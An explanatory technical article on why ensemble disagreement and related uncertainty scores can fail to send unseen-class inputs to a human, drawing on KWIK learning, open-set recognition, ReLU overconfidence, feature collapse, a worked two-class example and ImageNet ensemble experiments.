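# Unseen classes that an ensemble confidently assigns to a known label

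## Deferring when models disagree, and the classes they never saw

Many AI systems that classify inputs pass the hard cases to a human. One way to find them is to train several models for the same task, an *ensemble*, and compare its *members'* outputs. If the outputs differ enough, a person decides. This rule, *disagreement-based deferral*, assumes that errors show up as disagreement. The assumption is weakest for an *unseen class*, a category with no examples in the models' training data and no label among their possible outputs. Every member then gives a wrong label, and they may all give the same one.

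Something very similar happened with immune cells from the human thymus. *Consensus prediction of cell type labels in single-cell data with popV* (Ergen, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes popV, a program that labels single cells by their gene activity. It runs eight methods that transfer labels from a reference collection of cells already identified by experts, and scores each label by how many methods support it. Its designers expected the methods to agree on correct labels and differ on incorrect ones. This was roughly true for lung cells, where 98% of the labels with all eight votes matched the experts' exactly, compared with fewer than half of those with three or fewer votes. The thymus samples, however, contained plasmacytoid dendritic cells, and the reference had no such label. Seven of the eight methods labeled them as B cells or plasma cells, which belong to the antibody-producing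 line. The eighth labeled them "dendritic cell", the closest label available. One of the seven, OnClass, can output cell types missing from the reference, but it labeled none of these cells correctly.

Two-thirds of these cells still scored 5 or lower, low enough to prompt a second look. The rest scored 6 or higher, a range in which more than 90% of the lung labels had been correct. A biologist can identify the mislabeled cells by two marker genes, but the vote doesn't provide that knowledge. The same eight methods, which largely missed this gap in the reference, caught others in the same tissue. For example, cortical thymic epithelial cells, also scarce in the reference, received a scatter of labels and a low score.

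### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes the deferral rule in a learning-theory framework called KWIK, in which a learner may decline to answer. The learner starts with a set *H* of hypotheses, each a function from inputs to outputs. An environment picks one hypothesis, *h\**, as the truth and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts an output or returns ⊥, meaning "I don't know". It observes the correct output, sometimes with noise, only after returning ⊥.

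The guarantee has two parts. First, with probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in a run must lie within a tolerance ε of the truth. Second, the number of ⊥ answers must stay under a fixed bound, ideally one that grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe *H*. Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the first by always answering ⊥.

For a finite *H* and noise-free observations, a simple algorithm meets both conditions. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. When a new input arrives, the algorithm returns an output if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it. If any two differ, the algorithm returns ⊥, observes the true output and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, so the algorithm can return ⊥ at most |*H*| − 1 times.

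Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner knows this but not who the two are, and wants to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. Memorizing the outcome for each possible group could take 1,024 evenings.

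KWIK is attractive for safety because its guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs, so future inputs need not resemble past ones. (*Open-Category Classification*, a forum post that links this literature to AI safety, states that KWIK assumes independent draws from one distribution, which contradicts the 2008 definition.) At first sight, a KWIK learner should cope with any kind of novelty.

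It does not, because the guarantee rests on *realizability*, the assumption that at least one hypothesis in *H* is correct. The true hypothesis fits all the data, so the algorithm never eliminates it, and when the remaining hypotheses agree, they must be correct. If *H* does not contain the true hypothesis, their agreement no longer guarantees that they are correct. Under Li, Littman and Walsh's definition, when the target lies outside *H*, the bound on ⊥ answers must still hold, but the predictions need not be accurate. They left the unrealizable case as an open problem.

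The feedback rule makes this worse, because a KWIK learner observes the correct output only after it returns ⊥. If all its hypotheses agree on a wrong answer, it returns that answer and sees no correction, so it rules out none of them and will return the same answer the next time.

### Ambiguity in learned goals

In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, proposed using methods of this kind to predict a harder kind of label, what people want. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that a system learning human values from examples will encounter situations the examples do not settle, and that it should then stop and consult someone. They called the task of spotting these situations *inductive ambiguity identification*.

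They illustrate this with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. The photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A KWIK learner with two hypotheses, "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness", would do better. The two hypotheses give different labels to a bright photograph of an American tank, so the learner returns ⊥, and the human's answer eliminates the wrong hypothesis.

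This differs from asking many questions about one concept. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, on Arbital, points out that a learner committed to brightness could ask its user about one intermediate light level after another and end up with a very exact boundary for the wrong concept. The learner needs to notice that a second concept fits the same data.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledged the proposal's limits. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability distribution over its own parameters, can become uncertain about the bright American tank only if it has "the right variables", here one that tracks whether light matters, and they wrote that getting these is quite difficult in practice. They also called realizability a strong assumption and noted that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. Ideally, they wrote, the procedure would notice when the world contains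 patterns that none of its hypotheses models well, and would flag the affected predictions. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same agenda, gives a reason to expect such patterns, which is that the learner can only hold hypotheses that fit inside it, and the universe is too large to fit. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the realizability assumption by allowing some approximation error, but Taylor and colleagues warn that the number of human labels may then grow exponentially.

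### When the right label is not on the list

Suppose the army now photographs a British tank on a cloudy day. The brightness hypothesis gives "American". The tank-type hypothesis has only two types to choose from, so if the British outline is closer to the American one, it also gives "American". The hypotheses then agree, so the learner answers "American" without asking anyone.

A classifier's *label space* is the fixed list of labels it can output. Every hypothesis assigns each input a label from that list. If the correct label for an input is not on the list, all the hypotheses are wrong about that input, whether or not they agree, so their agreement on it is no evidence of correctness.

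Agreement can still be good evidence on average, which makes the failure easy to overlook. PopV's figure of 98% for unanimous labels comes from one collection of lung cells. Most inputs in such a test may well belong to known classes, and for those a unanimous vote is good evidence. But the figure can't be assumed to hold for a batch of cells with a different share of unseen types, and no one can correct it in advance without knowing how common those types are and how often the methods agree on them.

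Adding members of the same kind does not help either. A new and different member might supply a missing hypothesis if its label is on the list, but if the label itself is missing, every added member with the same list will also be wrong. The extra members only give a more precise estimate of what models with this training and label space tend to output.

The members may still disagree on an unseen class. Training fits the members to the labels of known classes and leaves their behavior on other inputs largely unconstrained, so small differences between them can produce different answers on unfamiliar inputs. When that happens, deferral works. In the KWIK setting, one such disagreement is enough: the human supplies a label that no hypothesis could have produced, and the algorithm eliminates every hypothesis, leaving an empty set, which shows that *H* was inadequate from the start. However,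 nothing guarantees that the members will disagree on even one input from an unseen class.

Ensemble members may also agree on an unseen class, because members trained on the same classes tend to learn the same distinguishing features, and the unseen class may share them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs, however little it resembles either. They list ensembling among the interventions that do not fix this problem.

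Making the members of an ensemble less alike can help. When Ergen and colleagues replaced their eight methods with eight variants of a single one, the vote tracked accuracy less well. Varied methods are more likely to disagree on a wrong label, but they can still agree on one, as the original eight did when they mislabeled the plasmacytoid dendritic cells.

### Open space and the sum to one

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues approached the same gap from computer vision. Their 2013 paper, *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formalized the task of *open-set recognition*, in which a classifier must label inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from classes that appear only after training. Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary, trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds. It labels a raccoon as a dog because the raccoon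 falls on the dog side of the boundary, where every input counts as a dog however far it is from the training examples.

They measure this overreach as *open space risk*. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 where the classifier recognizes the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let *O* be the open space, far from any training example, and let *S* be a large ball that contains both *O* and the training examples of the class. Then

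R(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*

This risk is the share of the region labeled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. For a flat boundary, the share approaches 1 as the ball grows, because the labeled region is unbounded while the known dogs occupy a bounded part of the space. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as one possible definition of the risk. They define the aim of open-set recognition as keeping both this risk and the ordinary training error low.

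An ensemble of such classifiers has the same problem. The MIRI talk describes a KWIK learner as several lines through a scatter of points, all consistent with the labels, and a new point is ambiguous if it falls between the lines. But lines that separate the same two clusters usually run in similar directions. Far from the data, two lines that cross at an angle of 10 degrees disagree over about one-eighteenth of the plane and agree on the rest. Adding more lines between these two does not enlarge the region of disagreement.

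Neural network classifiers have a constraint of their own. The last layer computes a raw score *z* for each known label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(*k*) = exp(*z_k*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*)

The softmax denominator sums over only the known labels, so their probabilities add up to one and leave nothing for "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so an input with weak evidence for every label can get as confident a prediction as a clear example of one label. Averaging over an ensemble still leaves no probability for "none of these", because the average of several lists that each sum to one also sums to one.

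Rejecting any input whose highest probability falls below a threshold guards against confusing one known class with another, but it still assumes a closed list of classes, as Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) argue in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, add that in margin-based classifiers such as the support vector machine, confidence rises with distance from the boundary, so an unknown input far from all known classes may receive a known label with very high confidence. *Learning and the Unknown*, another survey, states that "uncertain is not unknown" and finds a catch-all garbage class insufficient as well.

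### Three kinds of score, and how to grade them

Researchers try to detect unseen classes by computing a score from a model's behavior and flagging the input when the score crosses a threshold. Three kinds of score matter here.

Disagreement scores measure how far apart the members' predictions lie. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, take each pair of members, compute half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and average over all pairs. A more common choice is *mutual information*. Write H for entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels share it equally. For *K* members with predictions p₁ to p_K and average prediction p̄,

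MI = H(p̄) − (1/*K*) Σ H(p_i)

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the popularity of ensemble diversity to an intuition that diverse predictions indicate a shift in the data. Both disagreement scores are zero whenever the members output identical probabilities, which can happen in two ways. In *confident agreement*, all members give the same label high probability. In *shared doubt*, all members spread their probability over the same several labels, so they are unsure without disagreeing.

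Average confidence uses p̄ alone, measured by either its largest probability or its entropy. It falls when the models are all uncertain as well as when they disagree, so it catches cases that mutual information misses, but it also flags ambiguous inputs from known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which known label applies from uncertainty about whether any does. A confidence score measures only the first, and it doesn't flag inputs on which the models confidently agree.

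A *novelty detector* tests whether an input resembles the training data, whatever label it would receive. A standard version takes the features a network computes just before its final layer and measures their distance from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary (the Mahalanobis distance). Such a detector can flag an input even when every ensemble member confidently gives it the same label. How well it works depends on whether the unseen class is *near* a known class, meaning that the two closely resemble each other in the model's features, or *far* from it. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs may compute similar features for an airplane and a cat, even though the two look very different to people.

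Two metrics summarize how well a score detects unseen classes. *AUROC* is the chance that the detector scores a random unseen-class input above a random known-class input; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *FPR@95* is the share of unseen-class inputs the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs, so lower is better. If a human reviews everything the system rejects, an FPR@95 of 60% means the reviewer sees 5% of known-class inputs but never sees 60% of unseen-class inputs. AUROC covers all thresholds, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still do badly at the threshold an operator's review capacity allows.

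Novelty detectors can fail badly on these measures too. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, and the two overlapped so much in its feature space that the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the researchers also fitted a linear classifier to the features of images labeled as known or unseen, though a deployed system could not have those labels. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder collections of unseen images, and they treat the remaining error as error that no detector using the same features could remove.

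## A worked example with two known classes and four unseen ones

An unseen class can go undetected by ensemble disagreement only, by a novelty detector only, by both or by neither. A model with two inputs is enough to show all four outcomes. The example is constructed, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

Each input is a point (*x*, *y*). Class A has its center at (−2, 0) and class B at (2, 0), and the points of each class scatter around the center with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The label space contains only A and B. Three linear members each compute the log-odds for B, which is the natural logarithm of P(B)/P(A):

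- Member 1: 2*x* + 0.6*y*
- Member 2: 2*x* − 0.6*y*
- Member 3: 2*x* + 0.1*y*

Log-odds of *s* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*s*), so 0 means 0.5 and 4 means 0.98. All three members separate A from B almost perfectly.

An input goes to a human if any of three scores crosses its threshold. The threshold for mutual information is 0.1 nats (the units of entropy when the logarithm is natural), which almost no known-class input reaches. The threshold for the entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.325 nats, its value when the averaged probability of the likelier label is 0.9. About 4% of known-class inputs exceed this second threshold and so also go to a human. With two labels, neither score can exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

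The novelty detector measures a point's distance to the nearer class center in standard deviations. This equals the Mahalanobis distance here, because both classes spread equally in every direction. In two dimensions, a fraction e^(−*r*²/2) of a class's points lie more than *r* standard deviations from its center. The detector flags points more than 3.72 standard deviations away, a distance that only 0.1% of a class's points exceed.

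### Four unseen classes, one point each

Suppose an unseen class lies at (10, 1). The members' log-odds are 20.6, 19.4 and 20.1, so even the least confident gives A a probability of about four in a billion. Mutual information and entropy are practically zero. But the point is 8.06 units, or 16.1 standard deviations, from B's center, so the novelty detector flags it easily.

At (0, 10) the members' log-odds for B are 6, −6 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.998, 0.002 and 0.731. The average probability is 0.577, with an entropy of 0.681 nats. The members' entropies average 0.206 nats, because two members are nearly certain. The difference, 0.48 nats, is the mutual information. The point is also 20.4 standard deviations from either center, so every score flags it.

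At (0, 0) every member gives B a probability of exactly 0.5, so mutual information is zero and entropy is at its maximum of 0.693. Real networks also show this kind of shared uncertainty. The distance is 4.0, just over the limit, but a detector set to the 99.99% limit of 4.29 would miss it.

The last class lies at (2.3, 0.3), close to B. The three members give log-odds of 4.78, 4.42 and 4.63, or probabilities of 0.992, 0.988 and 0.990. All three are more confident here than at B's center, where they give 0.982. The distance is 0.85, and about 70% of genuine B inputs lie farther out, so a distance limit low enough to flag this point would also send most of class B to the human.

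| Unseen class | Members' probabilities of B | Mutual information (nats) | Entropy of average (nats) | Distance (standard deviations) | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | all above 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.1 | novelty detector |
| (0, 10) | 0.998, 0.002, 0.731 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 20.4 | all three scores |
| (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 4.0 | entropy, novelty detector |
| (2.3, 0.3) | 0.992, 0.988, 0.990 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.85 | nothing |

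Real classes are spread over a region rather than concentrated at a point, and this matters most for the unseen class at (0, 0). If that class had the same spread as A and B, the novelty detector would flag only about a third of its inputs, because the rest would fall within 3.72 standard deviations of A or B. The entropy threshold would flag about 97% of the class's inputs.

### Why the members differ in one direction only

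The members have the same weight on *x* but different weights on *y*. Training on A and B tends to produce this pattern. The classes differ in *x*, so every member has to use it. Both classes have the same distribution of *y*, so the ideal weight on *y* is zero, but training on a limited sample can produce small weights of either sign.

A cleaner version holds for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, build on the known result that gradient descent converges to the solution with zero training error nearest its starting weights. Every gradient step is a weighted sum of training inputs, so training never changes the weights in a direction at right angles to all of those inputs. Members with different random starts therefore keep their differences in those directions and lose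 them everywhere else. They give identical outputs on any weighted sum of training inputs, including a training input multiplied by a hundred, which may be very unlike anything in the training set.

In the two-class example, each member's log-odds scale with distance from the origin along any fixed direction. Where the members agree on the label, they all become more certain of it as distance increases. The outer two of their three boundaries cross at an angle of 33 degrees, so the members give different labels in only about 19% of directions. Farther up the *y* axis, at (0, 100), their probabilities are practically 1, 0 and 1. Mutual information levels off at about 0.64 nats in that direction and goes to zero along the *x* axis.

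Poor training doesn't explain the members' confident agreement, because the exact answer is even more confident. If A and B are equally common, the true log-odds for B are 16*x*, which is 160 at (10, 1) and 36.8 at (2.3, 0.3), far above anything the members produce. This certainty would be justified if A and B were the only possibilities.

Training on more data can remove useful disagreement, because the weights on *y* should shrink toward zero. If they shrink to a tenth of their size, mutual information at (0, 10) drops from 0.48 to 0.03 nats, and deferral based on disagreement no longer catches that class. Each member's prediction is now uncertain, so the entropy of the average still catches it, as does the distance.

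### ReLU networks far from their training data

Many neural networks, though nonlinear overall, become linear far enough out. A ReLU network passes its intermediate values through max(0, *t*), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As long as the same units stay positive, the network computes one linear function plus a constant. This divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own such function, and the outermost regions extend to infinity.

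Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows for a single network. Take an input *x* and multiply it by an ever larger number α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it. There are finitely many of them, so beyond some α the path stays in one region for good. In that region the score of label *k* is α⟨*v_k*, *x*⟩ + *a_k*, where *v_k* holds the label's weights and *a_k* is a constant. One label has the largest product ⟨*v_k*, *x*⟩, and its lead over every other label grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns this lead into a probability that tends to 1:

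p(*k*) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k} exp(α⟨*v_l* − *v_k*, *x*⟩ + *a_l* − *a_k*)) → 1

The result holds for almost every *x* unless two labels have identical weights in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Rescaling the softmax, a common fix for overconfidence, does not help, because a large enough α still produces high confidence under any fixed rescaling.

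They also measured how much they had to brighten each image of random noise before a network reached 99.9% confidence in some label. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two collections of small photographs. Most of the brightened images had pixel values outside the valid range, and the theorem does not strictly apply to images, whose values are bounded. But after the researchers moved the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

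The theorem concerns one network, and members of an ensemble could still be certain of different labels. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the analysis to ensembles by letting a single input feature grow without limit. If every weight in each member's outermost region is nonzero, the highest probability, the variance between members, the entropy and the mutual information all settle at fixed values. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such scores cannot reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. However, the proof shows only that the scores stop changing, not whether they settle high or low. In the two-class example, mutual information settles at 0.64 nats in one direction and at zero in another. Ulmer and Cinà's plots on a toy dataset fit this reading, since the large regions of constant uncertainty were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged the members to differ.

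How much variation between members would be enough? Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, give a formula for two labels. They replace fixed weights with a bell-shaped distribution that has mean μ and covariance Σ. For an input with features φ, the averaged prediction then has log-odds of approximately

*z* = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

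The numerator is the average member's log-odds, and φᵀΣφ is the variance of the log-odds across members. Far from the data, both the numerator and the square root grow in proportion to distance, so *z* levels off and confidence stays below 1. This requires the weights to vary across members in the direction of travel. In the two-class example the weight on *x* does not vary, so *z* = 2*x* along that axis and confidence approaches 1. If the weight had a standard deviation of 0.5, *z* would level off at 6.4, which is still a confidence of 99.8%. "Fixes" in the title therefore overstates the result. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) also notes that such networks can remain overconfident, though less so than ordinary ones.

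A classifier's confidence does not have to grow with distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of bumps centered on the training points, gives all labels nearly equal probability for inputs far enough from every training point. Later work builds similar guarantees into ReLU networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates the others far from the data, and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a separate network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

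These guarantees would help at (10, 1) but not at (2.3, 0.3). Hein and colleagues found a similar difference in one of their experiments. They trained a digit classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels on noise images, including the worst case they could find near each one. The share of clothing pictures that it accepted as digits (FPR@95) fell from 12.1% to 0.3%. For handwritten letters, which look much more like digits, the share fell only from 37.4% to 31.3%.

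### The outer leaves of a random forest

Decision trees reach the same result without any growth in confidence. A tree applies a series of tests, such as *x* > 0, until the input reaches a final region, called a leaf. The tree's probability for a label is the share of training points in that leaf with that label. A random forest is an ensemble of such trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) explains that forests are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs because the leaves at the edge of the training data extend outward without limit, and the probabilities within each leaf are constant.

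A single test at *x* = 0 separates A from B. The leaf on the right contains only B points, so the tree gives B a probability of 1 at (2, 0), (10, 1) and (1,000, 0). Other trees may place the test a little to the left or right, but they all agree on these three points. If no tree tests *y*, the forest makes the same prediction at (0, 10) as at (0, 0). Its trees may disagree at both points, since some will place the test just left of zero and others just right of it, but the value of *y* doesn't affect that disagreement.

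A forest also measures the similarity of two points by how often they end up in the same leaf. This measure can fail to detect novel inputs because, as Feng, Desai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, all points in an unbounded region can have exactly the same similarity to the training data, however far out they lie. They instead use the forest's similarities to learn how much each input feature should count in an ordinary distance. They then compare an input's distance from the nearest training points of one class with its distance from the nearest points of other classes.

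Their test resembles the example here, with seven clusters of points in a plane, three known and four unseen. An ordinary forest labeled every known-class point correctly but caught none of the unseen-class points, because it had no way to reject an input. The test does not show how many a threshold on the forest's votes would have caught. The distance-based version caught 93% of unseen-class points, but its accuracy on known classes fell to 95.9%. The same method with unweighted distances caught 77%, so what the forest had learned about the features helped detect unseen classes.

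Other methods change the leaves. Dey and colleagues replace each leaf's constant probability with a bell-shaped density that fades with distance, so predictions far from the data fall back to how common each class is. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) fits each leaf with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty rises with distance from its training points.

### When the features lose a coordinate

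So far the novelty detector has measured distance in the original inputs rather than in a network's features. Since *y* does not help tell A from B, a network might discard it.

A fifth unseen class at (2, 10) is easy to detect when both coordinates are available. It is 20 standard deviations from B's center, and the members' log-odds of 10, −2 and 5 give a mutual information of 0.47 nats. Without *y*, it lands exactly on B's center, every member gives B a probability of 0.98, and no score computed from *x* alone can distinguish it from a typical example of B. The class at (0, 10) also becomes harder to detect because it now coincides with (0, 0). Its distance drops from 20.4 to 4 standard deviations, and the disagreement between members disappears. The class at (10, 1) remains 16 standard deviations away because it differs from B mainly in *x*.

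*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this loss *feature collapse*. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that when a network maps an unfamiliar input onto the features of a familiar one, both inputs must have the same distance from every class center and the same estimated density.

Training normally causes some collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that the variation within each class tends to vanish from a deep classifier's final features, while the averages of *C* classes become the corners of a regular figure with *C* − 1 dimensions. For two classes, that figure is a line segment, so a network that reaches this state keeps only one number, the position between A and B.

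In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for training data from a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. They assume that *domain features*, the properties that identify the domain, are independent of the properties that separate the classes. A representation that keeps exactly the information needed for the labels then contains no information about the domain. Real networks may not compress that far, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not measure the lost information directly.

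The experiments show a substantial loss. The researchers fine-tuned a network on each of several single-domain image collections, then tested it on images from other domains and on held-out classes from the same collection. The table gives the average FPR@95 over ten collections.

| Detector | Images from other domains | Held-out classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, fine-tuned network | 38.9% | 61.8% |
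| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned features | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| Nearest neighbors, fine-tuned features | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Nearest neighbors, general-purpose features | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| General-purpose filter, then nearest neighbors in fine-tuned features | 2.5% | 64.3% |

A network trained on colon tissue accepted 38.2% of handwritten digits as tissue when the detector used the network's highest probability. With the Mahalanobis distance, the error rate was 16.2%. It would be about 95% if nothing in the features distinguished other domains from the training data, so the collapse was only partial.

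Yang and colleagues took the general-purpose features from DINOv2, a network trained on a wide variety of images, and did not fine-tune it. DINOv2 kept the information that fine-tuning discards, so it detected almost every image from another domain. It did worse than the fine-tuned networks on held-out classes because its features were not specialized for the differences between, say, two types of tissue. The researchers therefore used it as a first filter and passed the remaining images to a detector that used the fine-tuned features. This nearly eliminated the errors on other domains, but errors on held-out classes stayed at about 64%.

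Another remedy changes the training. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* constrains the network so that a change in the input must change the features, but only by a limited amount. In the two-class example, this constraint would preserve *y* and therefore the distance between (2, 10) and B. It would not help with the unseen class at (2.3, 0.3), which lies among genuine examples of B even with both coordinates intact.

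## Five ImageNet networks shown objects from unseen classes

In 2022 Xia and Bouganis used photographs to measure how often the problem in the two-class example occurs in real networks. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 of the 1,000 object classes in the standard ImageNet collection. The networks differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training images. On new images from the 200 known classes, the individual networks misclassified 19.0% on average, and the ensemble misclassified 16.3%.

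The researchers then tested the networks on nine collections of images from outside those classes. Near-ImageNet-200 contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the known ones. Caltech-45 contains objects, OpenImage-O varied photographs, iNaturalist plants, and Textures surface patterns. One medical collection shows colon tissue under a microscope, and another contains frames from colonoscopy videos. The eighth collection is random noise. The last, ImageNet-O, contains images that a trained network had confidently mislabeled.

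### Disagreement compared with average uncertainty

Rearranging the definition of mutual information splits an ensemble's total uncertainty into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/*K*) Σ H(p_i) + MI

The left side is the *ensemble entropy*, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the *average entropy*, measures how unsure the members are individually. Mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between each member's prediction and the averaged one. If disagreement between members is what distinguishes unseen classes, mutual information alone should detect them well.

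It did not. The table gives the share of unseen-class images that each score accepted as known (FPR@95).

| Score | Average of nine collections | Near-ImageNet-200 | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 62.1% | 82.3% | 70.8% | 59.2% |
| Energy, single network | 47.7% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.2% |
| Ensemble entropy | 58.0% | 80.9% | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Average entropy | 57.5% | 80.4% | 66.5% | 52.3% |
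| Mutual information | 78.8% | 84.2% | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Energy, averaged over the ensemble | 43.4% | 80.5% | 57.4% | 40.1% |

Mutual information performed worst in every column, behind even a single network's entropy. Suppose each score's threshold is set so that 50 of 1,000 known-class images go to a human. Of 1,000 iNaturalist plants, about 100 would also go to a human with mutual information, about 410 with a single network's entropy, and about 600 with averaged energy.

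On iNaturalist, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.82, so a random plant usually produced more disagreement among the five networks than a random known-class image. This suggests that the networks did not confidently give most of the plants the same wrong label, which would have put mutual information near zero for most plants and the AUROC around 0.5 or lower. Even so, 90% of the plants fell below the threshold, which was set so that only the 5% of known-class images with the most disagreement exceeded it.

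Xia and Bouganis explain that the disagreement was modest because the individual members were unsure on most unseen-class images, and mutual information is high only when members disagree confidently. For example, if all five members spread their probability evenly over the same ten labels for an unseen-class image, the ensemble entropy is 2.30 nats and the mutual information is zero. If four members are certain of one label for a known-class image and the fifth is certain of another, the ensemble entropy is only 0.50 nats, but all of it is mutual information. A mutual information threshold that accepts the second image must also accept the first, whereas an entropy threshold can accept the second and reject the first.

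Much of the failure came from images on which all the members were uncertain, which average entropy detects. Among images with the same average entropy, mutual information had a similar distribution for known and unseen classes, though it was slightly higher on Textures, so disagreement added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

The networks may still have confidently agreed on wrong labels for some plants, but the study does not count unanimous wrong labels. Average entropy flagged 47.7% of the plants as uncertain, so the networks can have confidently agreed on at most the other 52.3%. The share is probably lower, because moderately uncertain images also pass the threshold.

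### The energy score

The best score in the comparison uses information that softmax discards. Softmax uses only the differences between a network's raw scores *z_k*, whereas the *energy score* also depends on their size:

E(*x*) = −log Σ_k exp(*z_k*)

With two labels, raw scores of 12 and 8 give the first label a probability of 0.982, and so do scores of 4 and 0. But the energies are −12.02 and −4.02. The higher energy, −4.02, indicates weaker evidence for the known labels taken together, so the detector treats that input as more likely to belong to an unseen class. If all five members gave scores of 4 and 0, they would agree confidently, and energy could still flag the input when mutual information and entropy would not.

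Most of the improvement came from changing the score rather than from using an ensemble. Switching from entropy to energy in a single network lowered the average FPR@95 from 62.1% to 47.7%, and averaging the energies of all five networks lowered it further, to 43.4%. A single network with the energy score also did better than all five with entropy.

Xia and Bouganis suggest that ensembles help because each member acts as a separate detector of unseen classes. The members make different detection errors, so averaging their scores cancels some of these errors. If so, an ensemble can help even when its members disagree about the label of an unseen object no more than usual.

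Energy did not solve the problem of unseen classes that resemble known ones. On Near-ImageNet-200, every score accepted more than 80% of the images, and averaged energy had a slightly lower AUROC (0.776) than average entropy (0.798). An object that closely resembles a known class can produce large raw scores as well as a confident label.

### Why disagreement did well on ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O was the only collection on which mutual information did best. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images, so their differences showed up as disagreement instead of being hidden by the uncertainty they shared.

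The way ImageNet-O was built probably helped too. Its creators picked images on which one ResNet-50 was confident, and other networks would not necessarily give those images the same label with confidence. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 public ImageNet classifiers on the collection, and ResNet-50 did worst. Mutual information would, by construction, fail on a collection of images chosen because all five members confidently agreed on them.

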